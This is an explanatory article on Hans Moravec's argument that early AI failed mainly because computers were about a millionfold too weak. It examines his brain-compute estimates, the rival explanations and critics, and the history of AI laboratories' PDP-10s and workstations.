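# Compute starvation as an explanation of early AI's failures

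## Early AI, its two slumps and the explanation from weak computers

Artificial intelligence (AI) disappointed its founders for most of its first four decades. According to the compute-starvation account, the main reason was that computers were too weak, by a factor of about a million. "Compute" means the amount of calculation a program uses or has available. The account's chief author is the roboticist Hans Moravec. As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, he was trying to make a computer steer a camera-equipped vehicle around obstacles, and he had to wait several minutes for the computer to process each television picture. Moravec's *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) is the main early statement of the account. It contradicted the common opinion in the field that existing computers would be adequate if someone found the right program.

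The computer-vision researcher Samuel Albanie has revived the argument under the name *The Compute Theory of Everything*, which MBI Deep Dives also uses as a title. He recalls spending months on hand-designed vision systems before a simple system that used far more computation beat them in early 2021 (quoted in New Savanna, 2026).

### What the programs were for

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave AI its name in a funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for ten people and two months to work on machines that would use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They wrote that the computers of the time might well be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, "but the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". They thought the obstacle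 was that nobody could write programs that made full use of existing machines.

Most of the work that followed was symbolic AI, which used hand-written rules, logic and search over symbols. A theorem-proving program, for example, stores its axioms as strings of symbols and applies rules of inference to them, looking for a chain of steps that ends in the theorem. A chess program searches through positions and moves in the same way. The number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length, so programmers added heuristics, which are rules of thumb about which steps to try first.

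Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built one of the first theorem provers with the programmer Clifford Shaw, expected rapid progress. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the lecture in which Simon predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. By 1960 Simon was promising that machines could replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years", as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*.

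The chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The theorem prediction arguably came true in 1996. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, describes how a program called EQP ran for five weeks and proved a conjecture in algebra that had eluded mathematicians for sixty years. So two of the four predictions came true about thirty years late, on much faster machines. That is roughly what one would expect if weak computers had been the trouble, but also if programmers had needed thirty years to learn how to do it. In the letters that make up Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the predictions a highly successful piece of futurology and added, "I would make them again, and for the same reasons."

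In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM jointly demonstrated a program that translated 49 selected Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words. American agencies that wanted to read Soviet documents then paid for a decade of further work. The work went badly, largely because many words have several senses and a program cannot choose between them without information about what the sentence means. In 1966 an official committee concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation.

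One way around the problem was to limit a program to a small, simplified world. Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT for a 1971 thesis. It took typed English questions and orders about a simulated table of coloured blocks, and its sample conversation is still famous. Haigh notes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted the conversation, and said that the program never worked reliably even on blocks.

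According to the 1978 update of Moravec's 1976 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, chess programs played at a good amateur level, and an MIT system did algebra and calculus better in many ways than most humans trained in them. Speech programs could interpret spoken commands from vocabularies of a hundred words, and vision programs could perform tasks such as deciding whether there was a screw on the end of a shaft. Results were worst in seeing, hearing and common sense, which people manage without effort. In 1980, Moravec's vehicle, the Stanford Cart, still needed five hours to cover 30 metres of obstacle course.

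In the 1980s, AI's commercial hopes rested on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with human specialists. XCON, the leading example, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers into manufacturing specifications. Its first release had 480 rules, and the company claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1989 the company also had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and their rules, an expense few other companies could afford.

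### Two slumps, and two things that can slump

In the usual chronology, AI went through two slumps, the first from about 1974 to 1980 and the second from around 1987 through the 1990s. Before the first, the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a hostile report on British AI research in 1973, and the American military research agency DARPA was already losing patience with open-ended work. During the second, the market for specialised AI workstations collapsed in 1987, DARPA abandoned its self-driving land vehicle at the end of that year, and one company after another gave up on expert systems.

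Haigh accepts that the second slump happened but denies the first. Haigh's evidence, published in Communications of the ACM, is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society. Membership rose from 1,241 when Lighthill reported in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, supposedly the worst years of the first slump. This is good evidence that the community was growing, but it does not show whether AI programs were improving.

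Much of the dispute depends on the difference between an AI winter and a stall. An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in AI research, while a stall is a period in which AI systems stop improving, whatever happens to funding. The phrase "AI winter" goes back to 1984, when Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case to a conference panel: every startup fails, large companies lose interest, funding for anything connected with AI disappears, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. Almost everything in McDermott's scenario concerns money and reputation.

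Stalls in progress and slumps in funding need not coincide, and by Moravec's dating they mostly did not. His 1998 paper describes AI as stalled from 1960 to 1990, a period that includes the well-funded 1960s and the investment boom of the early 1980s. In the 1990s, when AI was deeply out of fashion, programs began to read print reliably, take dictation and drive vehicles across whole countries. If his dating is right, the stall ended just as the worst AI winter was setting in.

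So weak computers might explain the stall without explaining the winters. There could be an indirect link, since sponsors who see no results stop paying and laboratories without money keep their old machines, but each step needs its own evidence. Moravec's terms are confusing here because he uses both "frozen winter" and "long stall" to mean that the computers in AI laboratories were not getting faster.

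The stall also probably didn't affect every area of AI. Chess programs improved throughout, symbolic algebra became useful, and XCON did practical work for a company. The case for three lost decades is much stronger in vision, robotics and common sense, the areas closest to Moravec's own work.

### Measuring compute and its price

Moravec measures computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers or fetching a number from memory. The PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories in the 1970s, ran at slightly less than 1 MIPS.

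People who work on modern AI more often measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point arithmetic operation, an addition or multiplication of numbers stored as digits plus an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of work and MIPS measures speed, like miles and miles per hour. A 1 MIPS computer executes about 3 × 10¹³ instructions in a year. The computation used to train a modern model is also a total, measured in FLOP.

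MIPS is a crude unit. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that a MIPS figure depends heavily on the test program and the processor's design, and means little when the systems compared are very different. Moravec answered that the standard test suites usually agree to within a factor of two, which is close enough for an argument about factors of a million. Comparing a computer with a brain is much less reliable than comparing two computers, and no choice of test suite will fix that.

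Computers also got cheaper quickly in this period. A transistor cost about $100 in 1951, $1 in 1960 and eight cents in 1965. In 1976 Moravec estimated that the price of an electronic switch fell tenfold every five years, once gains in speed and reliability are included, which means that what a given sum would buy doubled about every eighteen months. He later estimated that for whole computers, computing power for the money doubled about every two years after the war, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s.

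If computing power per dollar doubles every *d* years, a *G*-fold shortfall closes in *d* × log₂ *G* years. A millionfold gap takes about twenty doublings to close, which is forty years at the early pace of one doubling every two years and twenty at the later pace of one a year. This is why Moravec could tell his colleagues that their machines were hopelessly inadequate and remain cheerful about it. But the formula only works if researchers keep spending the same amount on each machine. By Moravec's account, they spent less and less, and their machines stayed near 1 MIPS until 1990.

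### The account in four premises

Moravec never set the argument out as a list. It needs four premises:

1. Human-level performance requires a certain amount of computation, and clever programming cannot do away with most of it.
2. The machines available to AI researchers fell short of that amount by about a million times.
3. This shortfall held the field back, and not a lack of ideas or data.
4. Results follow as the power arrives.

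The 1976 essays put the gap at between a hundred thousand and a million times. By 1998 Moravec thought that a brain was worth about 100 million MIPS, which makes a 1 MIPS machine too weak by a factor of a hundred million. This revision matters less than it seems to, because it adds only about seven doublings to the twenty needed to close a millionfold gap. It matters more whether any of these figures is meaningful, which depends on how Moravec converted nerve tissue into computer instructions.

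The explanation depends mostly on the premise that the shortfall in computing power was the main thing that held the field back. Someone could accept that the machines were far too weak and still deny that this was the main problem, and McCarthy and colleagues came close to doing so in 1955. Moravec's early wording is also weaker than the premise. He called the shortfall "a reason for disappointing progress" in the original essay and "a major reason" in the revised one. Neither phrase rules out other major reasons.

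His best support is an account of a working day. The vehicle program took several minutes for each picture, and he often had to process tens of pictures, which took hours, to see whether a change had helped. He did not try many of the ideas he most wanted to test because they would have slowed the program by another factor of ten or a hundred, making a single test last days or weeks. Taking pictures at closer intervals needed very little new programming and would almost certainly have helped, but it was too slow.

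This argument is persuasive, and it makes it harder to choose between weak machines and missing ideas as the explanation. Researchers who cannot run experiments do not find out which ideas work. But if more computing power would have helped by letting them discover better methods, then the field lacked those methods as well as the power.

Moravec also compares AI to flight. He says an aeroplane without enough power for its weight is "heartbreakingly difficult" to design, but with enough power even a shingle will fly, and the designer can learn the finer points of aerodynamics from bad aeroplanes that get off the ground. The analogy works only if researchers already had crude methods that would succeed with enough computing power. Moravec thought they did. He wrote that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that only the lack of power made them impractical. McCarthy,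 his adviser, read the essay that same month and replied that this was "simply false". Much of the later argument depends on which of them was right about this claim.

Only the last premise, that results follow computing power, could be tested over time. In 1976 Moravec expected that the gap could close in about ten years. It did not, but AI laboratories did not get the machines either. The failure therefore counts against his forecast of what they would be able to use, but is not evidence for or against the premise.

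### Necessary, pace-setting or sufficient

People who cite Moravec often defend quite different claims. The weakest is that AI needed more computing power, and that no program for a 1 MIPS machine could have seen or reasoned as people do, however good the programmer. Moravec makes this claim in the original essay, where he says that many ideas of the time about how to reach AI left out "an essential ingredient". The claim is compatible with nearly any account of which ideas were missing. To refute it, someone would have to show human-level performance on a very weak computer.

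Moravec (1998) makes the stronger claim, in *Power and Presence*, that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". On this view, ideas still matter, but people develop them more or less as soon as machines can use them, so a chart of computing power can be used to predict when AI will advance. A field that had ample compute but made no progress for decades would be evidence against this claim.

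The strongest claim is that computing power plus ordinary effort is sufficient. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) comes close to making it. Moravec proposes building robots of gradually increasing ability, in roughly the order in which animals evolved, and says that this path "demands no great theories or insights", though they would help. The argument is that evolution produced intelligence in small steps without any understanding, so steady engineering should be able to do the same. The claim would be false if the power arrived, competent engineers spent years using it and the machines still could not do the job.

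In 1998 Hanson asked whose computer matters if computing power drives progress. If it is the typical researcher's, he argued, the way to speed up AI is to fire most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec tried to work out the effect. In his example, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would reach human-level AI in year 20. Firing seven-eighths of them and spending the savings on hardware would give the remaining 125 enough computing power by year 17. Keeping only ten would give them enough by year 14.

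But Moravec did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, and he conceded that if somebody gave a few researchers vast computing power overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". He still considered computer power "the pacing factor" under the conditions of the day. This is a real retreat from the claim that compute was sufficient, because it makes progress also depend on a large supply of people trying things, with compute the scarcer of the two at the time.

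### The rival explanations

Four other explanations compete with weak computers, and any of them could be partly true alongside it.

- Missing ideas: nobody knew how to write an intelligent program for a computer of any speed, and McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, saw no guarantee that existing ideas would be enough even with a billion times the processing power.
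- Missing data: programs lacked the enormous stock of knowledge, or of examples to learn from, that ordinary competence requires.
- Combinatorial explosion: the possibilities that a search must examine multiply exponentially as a problem gets larger, so that even a millionfold faster machine can handle only slightly larger problems.
- Withdrawn funding: sponsors stopped paying before the research had time to succeed.

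## Moravec's estimate of how much computing a mind needs

Moravec's comparison with underpowered aeroplanes was also hopeful. Birds, bats and insects had proved that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and thinking animals prove that intelligence is possible too. Moravec also argued that intelligence can't be terribly hard to produce, since it evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, in birds and in mammals. The first premise of the account still depends on an estimate of how much computing power a thinking machine needs.

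The comparison with aeroplanes is weaker here because engineers can calculate the power an aeroplane needs from its weight and drag, but nobody has a theory for calculating how much computation a thought needs. Moravec had to estimate the figure from brains, so every version of his estimate depends on some rule for equating an amount of nerve tissue with a number of computer instructions.

### Two calculations from 1976

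The first calculation in the 1976 essay covers only vision. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated the eye's output as a million-pixel picture, renewed ten times a second. He estimated that the visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation on such a picture, such as edge sharpening. If every layer does as much computing as the retina, the visual system performs 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 operations a second, each on a million-pixel picture.

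A PDP-10 running tightly written machine code needed at least 10 seconds for one such operation on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, which is a sixteenth of a million. A million-pixel picture would take it 160 seconds. The shortfall is then

10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million.

Moravec divided his estimate by ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and rounded the result down to 100,000 PDP-10s. He added that programs written in interpreted Lisp, AI researchers' favourite language, would need 10 to 100 times as many.

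Moravec used information theory to estimate the computing power of the whole nervous system. He defined a machine's "compute power" as the information in its changes of state, divided by the time they take. For a machine with *N* equally likely next states, each reached in time *t*, this is log₂ *N* / *t* bits per second. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to switch once a millisecond, which gives 40 × 10¹² bits per second. In one microsecond a PDP-10 could execute one of 2⁵ instructions on one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations, which gives 27 million bits per second. Many sequences of instructions end in the same state, so he reduced this figure to 10 million at most. The ratio of the nervous system's figure to the PDP-10's is 4 million, which he described as "about a million".

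This second calculation is much worse than the first. The measure increases with unpredictable change, so a box of randomly flickering lamps would score well on it. It also counts parts for the brain but instructions for the computer. In the same essay, Moravec also tried counting the computer's parts. He calculated that a processor made of 100,000 devices that switch in 100 nanoseconds could reach 10¹² bits per second if someone rewired it for each new task, which would leave the brain ahead by a factor of only 40. He acknowledged that much of the gap came from the computer being programmable, so the famous millionfold figure is a poorer measure of the weakness of 1970s electronics than it seems.

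The vision calculation avoids this trouble because it compares the same job done by nerves and by a program. Moravec seems to have come to agree. In 1998 he dismissed counts of neural switching as a way to measure computation, arguing that the result matters and "not the fuss in doing it".

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's later estimates start at the retina, whose wiring biologists know better than that of almost any other nerve tissue. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) repeats the figures from his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He puts the retina at a billion computations a second, the power of a Cray 2 supercomputer, and the brain at ten trillion. His 1998 estimate has four steps.

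1. A million fibres leave the retina. Each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. A million detections therefore take 100 million instructions, and ten rounds a second take 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

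Moravec's estimate allows 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce a thousand precisely timed pulses a second. His figure is for very efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at once without representing any of them. In *Ripples and Puddles* he warned that the requirement would rise, "maybe a lot", if the program had to represent every neuron. In 2000 he called the step from small pieces of nerve tissue to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation".

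Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, also estimated the brain's speed from its memory capacity. He supposed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte, for a total of 100 million megabytes. Computers have generally had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, so a brain with that much memory ought to run at about 100 million MIPS. This agrees with his first estimate, but the ratio reflects what computer buyers found convenient, and Moravec himself listed machines that depart far from it in both directions, such as video processors and time-lapse security cameras.

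The fourth step of the retina calculation is the shakiest, and even its anatomy is in doubt. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He found that Moravec had used a retina weighing 0.02 grams, while another researcher's measurements of its area and thickness imply 0.4 grams. With the higher figure, the brain is about 4,000 times as heavy as the retina, and the estimate drops from 100 million MIPS to about 4 million.

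### Checking the figure against chess

Moravec thought that computer chess supported his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second in its 1997 match against Kasparov. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a computer of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. He considered it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to a game so unlike anything brains evolved for, and he took the near equality of the two players as confirmation.

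The comparison with Deep Blue is a weak check on Moravec's estimate, because the claim that Kasparov used a thirtieth of his brain for chess comes from dividing Deep Blue's speed by that same estimate, not from any measurement. If a brain were worth a billion MIPS, the fraction would be one in 300, which is about as believable. Only a much lower estimate would have looked odd. At the 4 million MIPS that follow from the higher figure for the retina's weight, Kasparov would have needed three quarters of his brain for chess.

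Even that much assumes that Deep Blue used its computing power about as efficiently as possible, which was far from true. *Measuring hardware overhang*, an experiment published on the Alignment Forum in 2020, limited how many positions the modern chess program Stockfish 8 could search. The program played 10,000 simulated matches against slower versions of itself and older programs. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 with the equivalent of 68 MIPS, which is about 1/44,000 of Deep Blue's computing power and roughly the speed of a good desktop computer in 1994.

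Part of that factor is uncertain. The test gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which almost no desktop computer had in 1994, and the conversion from positions to MIPS can be off by a factor of two. Winning one match also doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* dates the best machine's rating passing the best human's to 2006. But none of these corrections is close to 44,000, and *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a follow-up to the experiment, gives Stockfish 8 a rating of about 3,000 on an ordinary 1997 desktop.

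This counts against the premise as it stands, because in chess clever programming eliminated nearly all of the computation. Moravec's figure of 100 instructions for an edge detection is likewise the number a particular program uses, and somebody might improve that program.

Early AI researchers would still have been short of computing power. Even Stockfish needs 68 times the speed of a PDP-10, and a PDP-10's memory held only about 1.2 megabytes. If better programs could also cut the computing needed for everything else people do by a factor of 44,000, which nobody has shown, Moravec's 100 million MIPS would shrink to about 2,300. A researcher with a 1 MIPS machine would still have had less than a two-thousandth of that.

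### Neurons, volume and the spread of later estimates

When the 1998 paper appeared, Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because the retina and the rest of the brain differ too much in structure. He preferred to count neurons. The retina has about 100 million and the brain, by his figures, has between 100 billion and a trillion, or only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small. This is backwards, because a smaller ratio gives a smaller estimate for the brain, between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Moravec's reply didn't mention the error.

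Moravec argued against using neurons as the unit. He said evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same materials and energy, so it should maximise computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. One neuron with ten thousand synapses might do as much computation as fifty neurons with fifty synapses each. This is a reasonable argument about what evolution would favour, but nobody has tested it by measuring how much computation a cubic millimetre of cortex performs.

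Sandberg's other objection was that the retina is an untypical sample. It is highly optimised, repeats the same pattern throughout and has to be flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Moravec agreed that it was untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with. He did not think anyone could tell whether relying on the retina made his estimate too high or too low. Evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into ordinary brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival and the retina has to be so thin. Or the need for transparency may have ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use.

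Sandberg also made an estimate that does not rely on the retina. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of about 100 neurons each and assumed that each column connects to 1% of the others, which gives 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals a second per link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions a second, or 10 billion MIPS, which is a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Carlsmith's review, for which he consulted more than 30 experts, mostly relies on the same kind of reasoning. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a pulse between once every ten seconds and once a second. If imitating the effect of one pulse, including any learning it causes, takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, imitating the whole brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹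 at under 10%. Moravec's 10¹⁴ is towards the low end of the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ range.

The computing needed to match the retina has become harder to estimate since 1998. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adjusts to enormous changes in brightness and signals when an expected flash fails to arrive. Two research groups have trained neural networks to predict the signals that retinal cells send to the brain. Scaled up to a whole retina, their networks would need about 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith gave these results little weight. Reproducing each cell's exact pulses may be much harder than doing what the retina does for vision, and programs that recognise the objects in a photograph can process ten larger pictures a second using about 10¹⁰ FLOP. He scaled all the retina figures up to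 a brain by weight, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, and got estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

He also tried the parts-counting method on a device whose real performance is known. The V100, a processor widely used for AI, has about 20 billion transistors that can each switch a billion times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip and counted each switch as one operation would rate it at 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, when it performs about 10¹⁴. An estimate that counts synapses could be too high for the same reason.

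The spread of eight orders of magnitude matters less to the compute-starvation account than its size suggests, because even the lowest figure, 10¹² a second, is a million times the speed of a PDP-10. The more serious difficulty is that Moravec's premise needs a minimum, and his methods do not give one. Neither do Carlsmith's, as he said explicitly; he asked how much computation would be *enough* to match a brain. Anyone who believed, as McCarthy did, that intelligence takes far less computation than brains use for it could accept every number above and still think that 1 MIPS might be enough.

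### Running a mind and training one

All these estimates count the computing needed to run a finished mind but leave out the computing needed to produce one, which is a very large omission for modern AI. Programmers no longer write most of what such a system does. They train it by running it on huge numbers of examples and adjusting it after each batch. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture, and its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much, according to figures that Carlsmith quotes. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played about five million games against itself during training.

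In 1998 Moravec expected manufacturers to do the learning once, on factory computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that would fit in a robot, and then copy the result into every robot. He presented this as a saving, since no robot would have to learn for itself. But he didn't include the factory computers in his estimate, and the dates he gave are only for the computer in the robot.

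A program that runs at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second and learns from as much experience as a 32-year-old has had, about a billion seconds, would use about 10²³ operations. This assumes that learning takes no computation beyond running the program. One brain-equivalent computer would need 32 years to do this. To finish in three months, a laboratory would need about 130 of them, and it would need them again for each design that failed.

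That generously assumes the program learns as efficiently as a child does. Children also start with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Moravec guessed that evolution took at most about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments" to produce that brain, and thought that engineering had already done much of the same work. If he was wrong about that, whoever trains the machine would also have to do some of the work that evolution did.

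So the arrival of a cheap brain-equivalent computer is weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. But the training computation that Moravec left out strengthens his diagnosis of early AI. At 1 MIPS, 10²³ instructions take about three billion years, so if training is the way to get an intelligent program, the machines of the 1970s were even more inadequate than he claimed. This only partly supports his account, though, because somebody first had to work out that the computing power should be used for training.

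### Higher estimates and later dates

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) reviewed his own forecasts. His estimate of the brain's computing power had risen a hundredfold, and his predicted date had moved by more than forty years.

| Time of forecast | Operations per second | Machine he had in mind | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, at a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
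| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, given the effort that went into weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | By about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | By about 2030 |

The first row is more cautious than Moravec's 1976 essay. In the essay, he estimated that a million small computers, at about $1,000 each, might equal a human. He expected their price to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, so the human equivalent would have cost a million dollars by 1986.

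The last increase, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴, came from Moravec's decision to scale up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. But his predicted dates slipped mainly because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for a big machine. Going from a budget of a few billion dollars to one of $1,000 adds more than twenty doublings to the delay, while the higher estimates add only about seven.

In 1998 Moravec defended the $1,000 target by asking why anyone would tie up a $20 million computer to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available cheaply. This conflicts somewhat with what he said about copying, since whoever used an expensive computer to produce the first such program could then copy it. Each copy would need its own machine, so the price of that machine determines when robots become profitable, but has much less effect on when researchers could build the first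 one.

The later dates have held up well as forecasts of hardware. Moravec noted that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than ten trillion operations a second, his 1988 figure for a whole brain. By 2020 a single V100, at about $10,000, reached his 1998 figure of 10¹⁴. If the price of that performance then halved every two years, the slow pace of the early post-war decades, it would fall to $1,000 in about 2027. That would put the hardware of 2026 close to Moravec's forecast.

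The result depends on which hardware counts. The V100 is a graphics processor, which gets its speed by doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. This suits edge detection and neural networks, but many other programs can't take advantage of it. Moravec made his forecast in MIPS, a measure of a general-purpose computer's speed. AMD's Ryzen 1800, a desktop processor of the late 2010s, runs at about 300,000 MIPS according to the benchmarks cited in *Measuring hardware overhang*. His target was about 330 times higher, a gap of a little over eight doublings.

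Either kind of shortage ended some time ago for anyone with enough money. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in 2020. That is four thousand times Moravec's highest estimate and more than the top of Carlsmith's main range. A machine also needs enough memory, and fast enough connections to it, to use such speed, but by then the main thing missing was a program worth running.

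## Why AI researchers' machines stayed at one MIPS for thirty years

The account's second premise is Moravec's estimate that AI researchers had about 1 MIPS of computing power from 1960 until 1990. He wrote that general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold over the same thirty years. Weapons laboratories kept moving to new supercomputers during that time.

### Cheaper computers instead of faster ones

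Moravec thought AI researchers' machines stayed at 1 MIPS because the researchers cut their spending on each machine as fast as speed per dollar rose. By his account, they had access to $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s and $1 million machines in the 1970s. In the early 1980s they were buying $100,000 minicomputers such as Digital Equipment Corporation's Vax, and a few years later $10,000 workstations such as the Sun-3. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer provided the same 1 MIPS.

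At the rates of improvement Moravec gives, speed per dollar doubled about fourteen times between 1965 and 1990, an 18,000-fold gain. The price of an AI researcher's machine fell 10,000-fold, so hardly any of the gain went into making it faster.

The gain went into more machines rather than faster ones. Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*, describes a "dilution" in which AI researchers acquired more and more computers even as their funding shrank. More research groups wanted a machine, and later every researcher wanted one. This was sensible, because a time-shared computer switches among its users' programs and slows down for everyone when it is busy. A workstation's rated speed was no higher, but its owner didn't have to share it.

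If a laboratory had kept spending $1 million on a single machine, it would have had 1,000 MIPS in 1990, when the price was $1,000 per MIPS, or somewhat less, because big computers usually cost more per MIPS than small ones. The chart *AI's Sudden Boil* shows AI researchers reaching 1,000 MIPS in 2000, so dilution delayed them by up to ten years. There would have been a shortfall anyway, since 1,000 MIPS is only a hundred-thousandth of Moravec's figure for the brain.

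### What the laboratories' records show

Digital built the computers that AI laboratories used most, and its engineers published their speeds. Bell, Kotok and colleagues (1978), in *The Evolution of the DECsystem 10*, give these averages for the PDP-6 and the three main PDP-10 processors that followed it:

| Processor | First delivered | MIPS | Price of the processor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-6 | 1964 | 0.25 | $120,000 |
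| KA10 | 1967 | 0.38 | $150,000 |
| KI10 | 1972 | 0.72 | $200,000 |
| KL10 | 1975 | 1.8 | $250,000 |

Moravec's own laboratory at Stanford was usually behind this list. Earnest (1995), in *SAIL Away*, recalls that McCarthy's group began building its time-sharing system in 1963 on a PDP-1 and sent heavier jobs to an IBM 7090 elsewhere on campus. The PDP-1's memory had a five-microsecond cycle, so it could not have executed more than 0.2 million instructions a second. A PDP-6 arrived in 1966. According to SailDart's *Hardware*, the main computer in 1974, when Moravec first wrote up his argument, was a KA10. This seven-year-old design ran at 0.38 MIPS, less than half the speed Moravec later gave for the PDP-10s of the 1970s. A KL10 donated by Digital came into service in 1976, according to SailDart's timeline, and the laboratory's system stayed in use until 1991.

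The speed of AI researchers' machines at Stanford rose about ninefold between 1963 and 1976, so it was not flat for the whole thirty years. Speed per dollar rose about ninetyfold over the same period. The machines' speed then stopped rising, and the flattest stretch includes the early 1980s, when companies were investing heavily in expert systems.

Moravec's early prices also look too high. He counts the PDP-6 among the machines that cost a few million dollars, but in 1964 Digital thought its computers had to sell for between $20,000 and $300,000. Memory and disks added a good deal to the price of a processor, and he may have been adjusting for inflation, since *AI's Sudden Boil* gives the early prices as "the equivalent of millions of dollars". Even so, the early laboratories probably paid less than he says and got less than 1 MIPS.

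Digital faced the same choice between speed and price. It kept the price of its PDP-10 line roughly level and made each model faster. In its minicomputer business, it also cut the price of a given level of performance by about 21% a year. Bell and colleagues thought that a processor as powerful as the PDP-6 could have sold for $10,000 in 1975, a twelfth of the original price. AI laboratories got more speed while they stayed with the PDP-10 line, but chose lower prices over more speed when they moved to minicomputers and workstations.

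Timings from the early 1980s confirm this without relying on MIPS ratings. Gabriel's *Performance and Evaluation of Lisp Systems* reports a four-year study of how fast different computers ran Lisp programs. One test, TAK, does little except call a small function about 64,000 times. Stanford's KL10 took 0.48 seconds. A Symbolics 3600, a workstation designed for Lisp, took 0.60 seconds, a Vax 11/780 took 0.83 and a Sun workstation took 1.44. The newer and cheaper machines were somewhat slower than the KL10, an old shared machine. TAK is a narrow test, and some people who ran it thought it worthless, but any test that put these computers within a factor of three of one another would support Moravec's point.

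His measure misses one real improvement. SUMEX-AIM (1978), a national computing centre at Stanford for AI in medicine, said in its annual report that it had added a second KI10 processor in 1976 because the first was overloaded. Users soon overloaded both. The two processors served 15 major projects and a group of pilot projects. Together they could run at most 1.44 MIPS, or about 0.1 MIPS for each major project if all of them were working at once. The managers changed staff schedules and encouraged people to run long jobs at night. They could not ask the same of doctors, and the slow response discouraged doctors from trying programs such as MYCIN, which gave medical advice.

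A researcher who left a machine like that for a 1 MIPS workstation might have had ten times as much computing power during working hours, although Moravec's chart would show no change. Moravec had complained in 1976 that long waits for results kept him from testing many of his ideas. For many researchers those waits probably got shorter in the 1980s, yet the programs still did not improve much in the areas he cared about. But a patient user of the old machine could have had a whole processor at three in the morning, so the largest program anyone could run had hardly changed.

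By about 1989 Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory (KSL), which then ran SUMEX's central computer, listed 43 Lisp workstations and 80 Apple Macintoshes, whereas eleven years earlier a national community had shared two processors.

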